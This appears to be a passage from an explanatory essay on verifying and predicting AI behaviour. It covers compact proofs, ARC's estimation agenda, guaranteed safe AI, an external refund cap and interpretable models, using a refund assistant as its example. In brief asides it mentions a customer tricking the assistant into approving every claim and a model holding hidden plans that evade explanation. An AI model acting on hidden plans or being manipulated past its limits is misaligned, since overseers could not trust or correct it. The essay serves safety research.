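The shop could instead write down an exact set of rewordings and run the assistant on all of them. If ten words in a message can each be kept or replaced with any of four alternatives, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions. If a deterministic assistant behaved consistently on every version, that would prove its consistency for that set, but the proof might not cover a customer who writes "pls" instead of "please".

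### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

The proofs so far make little use of what researchers have learned about circuits. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether this knowledge could shorten a proof. They trained 151 small Transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

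The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. To find a shorter one, the researchers studied how the models worked. The attention head gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, regardless of position, and copied whatever it attended to, so the model usually output the largest number.

The head's output is a weighted average of the numbers it reads, so a mixture of two smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worse of the two would alone. For the input 5, 12, 40, 30, a proof only needs to cover simpler inputs that keep the largest number, 40, and the last one, 30, and fill the other places with copies of one smaller number or of 40. This reduces the number of combinations from about 64⁴ to about 64³. The shortest proofs go further by treating many smaller numbers alike and assuming the worst case for all of them.

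| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat many smaller numbers alike | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third lowers the guarantee much more for a much smaller saving in computation. Knowledge of the mechanism still mattered in the third proof, because without a step that relied on some parts of the calculation barely varying, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9% with about the same amount of computation.

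The guarantees weakened because the explanation was incomplete. The researchers replaced parts of the network with simple approximations, which left small errors they could not explain. A proof has to assume that such errors combine in the most damaging way. For example, 100 errors of up to 0.01 could add up to 1, although errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.1. In one attempt, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was useless. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for models that matched the simple explanation more closely.

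These results are a convincing demonstration on a toy problem. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that they also give researchers a way to grade explanations, since a better one should allow a shorter proof or a tighter bound. But Gross and colleagues could check their answers by trying every input, and their task has an exact definition of "correct". Neither is true of a refund assistant, which also has many more layers in which unexplained errors could build up.

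### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has pursued this idea. According to its *Competing with sampling*, its main goal became, in 2025, to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling can.

The group's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that if people can estimate something about a network by running it on random inputs, a method that works from the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. Wu and Hilton's work on one-in-a-billion outputs was an early attempt at such a method. Hilton says in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. Success on these untrained networks would be a first step towards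 handling trained ones.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's long-term plan, in which researchers would estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate was acceptably small. The estimate would have to stay accurate during training, or training might lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic doubts that the method would reliably find a model's hidden plans. Such a plan may not affect the model's performance in training, so an explanation of that performance could leave it out. A member of the group replied in 2026 that the group had much clearer answers to most of these questions than a year earlier. The critic's doubt is reasonable until the method works on trained language models. Even if the method succeeds, it would give a shop an estimate that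 could be wrong, which is weaker than a certificate.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A broader programme aims to prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, say such a guarantee needs three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

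For the shop, the world model could describe orders, payments and everything a customer might send. The specification could say that no customer gets back more than she paid. The verifier would have to show that no message could lead the assistant to break this rule.

One objection to proving consistent behaviour is that nobody can write down what a good decision is. A shop's policy may allow refunds for items that "arrived damaged", but its database contains only the customer's word and perhaps a photograph. Engineers could prove that an AI assistant pays refunds only when the "damaged" box is ticked, but a customer could still get a refund for an undamaged item. The proof may also rely on a model of the world that leaves out later changes, such as the shop starting to keep receipts for a year.

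Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification, and it can allow for more possibilities than will occur. To prove that no customer gets back more than she paid, engineers can assume that customers might write anything, so they don't need to predict what customers will write.

This is a good answer for narrow rules about things a computer can record, such as payments. It is much less convincing for rules like "treat every customer fairly" or "refund only damaged items", where the hard part is connecting the formal rule to the facts. If the guarantee is a probability, it also depends on the probabilities in the world model. A proof that at most one refund in 10,000 is fraudulent would be of little use if it relied on too low an estimate of the number of dishonest customers.

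### A cap on refunds

The shop can prove some of these narrow rules without analysing the network at all. The assistant can only request a refund, and ordinary software makes the payment. Engineers could have that software handle each request like this:

1. Reject the request if the amount is zero or negative.
2. Send it to an employee if it would bring the order's refunds above what the customer paid.
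3. Send it to an employee if it would bring the day's automatic refunds above $5,000.
4. Otherwise, add the amount to both totals and pay it.

The daily cap can be proved in a few lines. The total starts each day at zero. Only step 4 can change it, and step 3 has just checked that the new total will be no more than $5,000. The total therefore starts within the cap and stays within it after each request, however many arrive. The proof does not depend on how the model behaves, so the cap also holds after a model update, or when a customer tricks the assistant into approving everything.

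The proof holds only if the assistant has no other way to pay out money, such as a tool for issuing gift cards, and the software checks and updates the totals in one uninterrupted step. If checking and updating were separate, two copies of the assistant could both read a total of $4,950, each approve $50, and bring it to $5,050. The first step is also necessary, because a "refund" of −$1,000 would otherwise lower the total and make room for more payments.

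With a cap, valid claims will have to wait for an employee on busy days after Christmas. The cap also limits only how much the assistant pays out, so the assistant could refuse every valid claim, or wrongly pay 100 claims of $50 every day, without exceeding the cap. The shop could send refusals to employees as well, but the assistant would then save them little work if most claims are refusals.

The cap is most useful alongside the evidence from testing. Suppose the assistant decides 1,000 claims a day, no order costs more than $200, and 1,000 error-free tests indicate that its error rate is below 0.3%. If future claims resemble the tests, wrong refunds should cost less than $600 a day on average. If they don't, and the assistant starts paying every claim, the cap still limits the loss to $5,000 a day. But the cap doesn't help the shop explain to a customer why the assistant refused her claim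 and paid her neighbour's.

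## Are systems built to be readable more predictable?

The shop could give customers reasons by making its decisions with a model short enough to read. Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and banks should use such models instead of opaque ones that are explained afterwards.

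She objects to such explanations mainly because they can't be completely accurate. An explanation that matched an opaque model on every case could replace the model. One that matches on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which those are.

This is a strong argument against software that imitates a whole model. It is weaker against an explanation that states a single rule, because a rule can be true without being complete. The shop would still have to test whether the assistant follows that rule, whereas with a readable model it could check by reading the model.

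### Foreseeing a decision

A rule list is a series of "if" rules in which the first one that fits decides the case. The shop's policy needs only three lines:

1. If the customer has no receipt, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if she bought the item 30 or more days ago, refuse.
3. Otherwise, refund.

An employee can tell without running anything that this list will reject a claim with a 45-day-old receipt, even if no such claim has ever arrived. She also knows exactly what will happen if the shop changes the 30-day limit to 14 days for its second country.

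Software can learn such lists from data. CORELS, one of Rudin's examples, looks for the list that minimizes the share of past cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be included.

Suppose CORELS learned from the shop's 10,000 past claims, in which every recent purchase had a receipt and no older one did. The list "if there is no receipt, refuse; otherwise, refund" makes no mistakes on these claims and has one rule, so its total is 0.01. Adding a date rule would raise the total to 0.02 without improving accuracy. CORELS would therefore learn a shortcut, as an opaque network might, and its preference for short lists would encourage this. But an employee who read the list could add the missing date check.

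Points scores are another readable form. This one pays any claim with at least 4 points:

| Fact about the claim | Points |
|---|---|
| The customer has a receipt | 2 |
| She bought the item less than 30 days ago | 2 |
| The item is faulty | 1 |
| She is a regular customer | 1 |

A regular customer with a receipt for a faulty kettle gets 4 points however old the kettle is. Four yes-or-no facts allow only 16 kinds of claim, so an employee can add up the points for all of them. She would find that the score breaks the policy for two kinds, both from regular customers with faulty goods: an old purchase with a receipt and a recent purchase without one. Raising the first two facts to 3 points each and the threshold to 6 would fix both.

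People do find short models easier to predict, as the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed, though not always easier to correct.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Many engineers assume that a readable model must be less accurate, which Rudin calls a myth for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

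- men aged 18 to 20: arrest
- anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences: arrest
- anyone with more than three earlier offences: arrest
- everyone else: no arrest

On data from one Florida county, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. The list has a flaw that anyone can see, since it predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old woman with three earlier offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record.

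This comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it might be readable if its owner published it. Better evidence comes from a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of who would fail to repay a loan, and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of model on the competition's data, which contain 23 facts about each applicant.

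| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (each corrects the ones before) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 73.1% |
| Readable two-layer additive model | 73.8% |

The results varied by about two points between test samples, so the small differences mean little. A single decision tree with seven possible endings also got about 72% right, and software found it in eight seconds.

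Broader comparisons support this result, which could otherwise reflect a lucky choice of dataset. Many of them test generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve for the effect of each fact and add up the results. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which seven such models were competitive with five opaque ones on 20 datasets. The paper's own additive model, which also includes effects for pairs of facts, ranked 11th of 29 on 100 datasets with numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 on 200 datasets with categorical outcomes.

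The most accurate systems are still usually opaque. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets and found that combinations of different models did best. It ranks models by Elo ratings, as in chess, which depend on how often one model beats another, not by how much. A model that was 0.1 percentage points better on nearly every dataset would get a far higher rating. The ranking is therefore compatible with Rudin's claim that the differences are small, but a bank that makes a million decisions might care about even half a percentage point, which is 5,000 decisions.

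Additive models do worse when facts matter mainly in combination, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out. For example, closing a window keeps a room warm in winter and cool in summer, so no single number describes the effect of closing it. A model can add an effect for the pair of window and season, but not for every combination of ten facts.

The shop would also have to try several readable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no decisions, none was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which would perform best. Methods that search for the shortest possible model took much longer to train.

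### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin attributes the small differences to the number of good models that a dataset allows. Marx and colleagues found that equally accurate models can disagree about individual people. Rudin treats this variety as an opportunity, because if thousands of different models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple.

In the formal version of the argument, every possible model is a point on a map, and similar models are close together. Suppose every complex model is within a kilometre of a simple one that behaves almost identically. If the region of good models contains a circle of one-kilometre radius, it must contain a simple model, because the model at the centre has a simple neighbour within the circle. If the region has room for ten separate circles of this size, it contains at least ten simple models.

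*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives another reason why the region is often wide. When luck partly determines an outcome, as with loan repayments, even the best model makes many mistakes, and complex models tend to learn chance patterns in the data. Analysts respond by using only simpler models, and a larger share of those are about equally good.

The argument doesn't guarantee a readable model for every problem. Its conclusion depends on how close the simple models are, and a model that is simple by a mathematical measure can still be hard for a person to follow. Where the argument applies, people can choose among models. Rudin and colleagues show software that lists the 1,365 best small decision trees for data on repeat offences. From a similar list for refunds, the shop could pick a tree that checks both the receipt and the date, even though its past claims gave no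 reason to prefer that tree.

### Why this does not settle language and images

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems. Recognising a chair in a photograph is not noisy, because the correct answer doesn't vary, so a model can be right almost every time. Complex networks outperform simpler models in vision and language. Images and text also don't come with facts already separated into variables. A table can have a column for "has a receipt", but no single pixel or word means "this kettle arrived broken".

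Some designs try to stay partly readable. Rudin's group built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But a network still computes which parts are similar, and nobody can read how it does that.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes concept bottleneck models, which split a decision into two steps. One network turns the input into scores for named concepts, and a second part makes the decision from those scores alone. For a photograph of a returned kettle, the concepts might be "dented", "used" and "original box". If the network wrongly gives "used" a high score, an employee can correct the score and see the new decision.

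However, the scores can carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose the first network gives 0.91 to dented kettles photographed on a shop counter and 0.93 to those photographed at home. An employee would read both scores as "dented", but the second part could learn to approve payment for one group and refuse it for the other. Researchers call this leakage, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classes it as a form of shortcut learning.

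*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing a model's accuracy with the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow 85% and the model reaches 92%, at least seven percentage points must come from other information. Such a model can behave erratically when people correct it. An employee who changes a concept score from 0.91 to 1 also erases the extra information hidden in the exact value, so a correct edit can make the decision worse.

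Some models, discussed in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), round every score to 0 or 1, which removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.93. But the first network could still pass on the location by wrongly marking an unrelated concept as present. Other designs give the second part direct access to the image, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) lists as another source of leakage.

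A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored almost zero (0.0017, against 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck) because it made its decisions from the image without using the concepts.

### Networks with most of their weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself easier to read. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

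The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it when they fixed everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks needed nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the answer to the end of the text.

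Another circuit allowed the researchers to predict mistakes on new inputs. The model uses the average number of opening brackets per token to determine whether a list contains another list and so needs two closing brackets. In a simplified version, one opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a higher average indicates a nested list. But two opening brackets in 20 tokens also give 0.1. The researchers therefore expected the model to use too few closing brackets when nested lists were long, and it did. They also caused mistakes by putting an extra opening bracket in a comment. Ordinary networks of similar ability, which are harder to read, also made the mistake with long lists, so reading the sparse model had revealed a fault in them too.

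This is some of the best evidence that a readable network is more predictable, but the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser also made it worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of remaining weights, and they doubt that models of this kind will ever match the best ones. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day to understand.

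*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights individually, far more than in ordinary networks. As with labelled neurons, these explanations do not yet show what the weights do together.

### A readable model with 8 billion weights

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a much larger language model, with 8 billion weights. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model can trace each token it writes to the prompt, to its training data and to concepts that people understand. According to the company, it performs about as well as models trained on two to seven times as much data. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* explains that every prediction has to pass through a layer of these concepts, much as in a concept bottleneck.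 *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that the company's models became both more capable and more readable as they grew.

These are the company's claims about its own model. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training the concepts to match human labels could make the model look readable even if the labelled concepts did not cause its decisions. The company gives examples in which changing a concept removed unwanted content, which is some evidence that the concepts do cause them. A stronger test would let outsiders choose the concepts, predict how the text will change, and count how often their predictions are right.

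### Letting a language model write the rules

The shop could instead use a language model to write a program from its policy, have employees check the program, and let the program decide. Customers would still write in their own words, so a language model would also have to fill in a short form for each claim. A first draft of the program might be:

1. If the customer has no receipt, refuse.
2. If she bought the item 30 or more days ago, refuse.
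3. If her message mentions something the form does not cover, send the claim to an employee.
4. Otherwise, refund.

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle for safety reasons, and a customer returns hers without a receipt. Her claim fails at the first step, so it never reaches the third, which would have sent it to someone. An employee who reads the draft can notice this and move the third step to the top.

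The program makes the same decision every time it gets the same form, on every copy and after every update to the language model, and any rule that employees correct stays corrected. Its three yes-or-no questions allow only eight different forms, so the shop can test them all.

The language model can still fill in the form incorrectly. If it gets each of the three answers right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete about 97% of forms correctly. The shop can reduce this risk by taking the receipt and the date from its own database, which leaves the model only one question to answer. After an update, the shop can run last month's messages through the old and new versions and see which answers changed. An assistant that decides claims directly has no intermediate answers to compare.

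The shop gives up flexibility. If a courier delivers a parcel on day 29, an assistant that weighs the whole message might give the customer more time. The program will refuse her unless its rules allow for late deliveries or the language model flags her case as unusual. But a model that flags too many cases creates extra work for the staff. If it sends them 15% of 1,000 daily claims, at two minutes each, they will spend five hours a day on them.

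### Readable and still wrong

A readable model can fail in new conditions like any other. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed a region of similar cases from each of 40 datasets, trained models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. They compared their readable additive model with LightGBM, a leading opaque method, on the 22 datasets that allowed a useful comparison. Both models lost accuracy on all 22. The additive model lost less on 18 of them, but two datasets with very large differences account for much of its average advantage. The researchers also left out 13 datasets on which both models failed completely in the missing region, so real losses could be worse.

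The additive model does let a reader see where its curves are only guesses, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure. The researchers plot each curve above a chart of how many training cases lie at each point. A shop whose past claims were all for items under $200 could see that the model had no evidence about a $900 camera, and send that claim to an employee.

Readability also disappears as models grow. An additive model of the FICO data that includes every pair of its 23 facts would have 23 curves and 253 surfaces to inspect. Rudin warns that older methods can produce 200 conditions where five would do. An employee can still follow one claim down a list of 200 rules to the first rule that fits. But the last rule applies only to claims that fit none of the other 199, so she can't tell which claims it will decide without understanding all the rules above it. If someone changes the fifth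 rule, any of the 195 below it may then apply to different claims.
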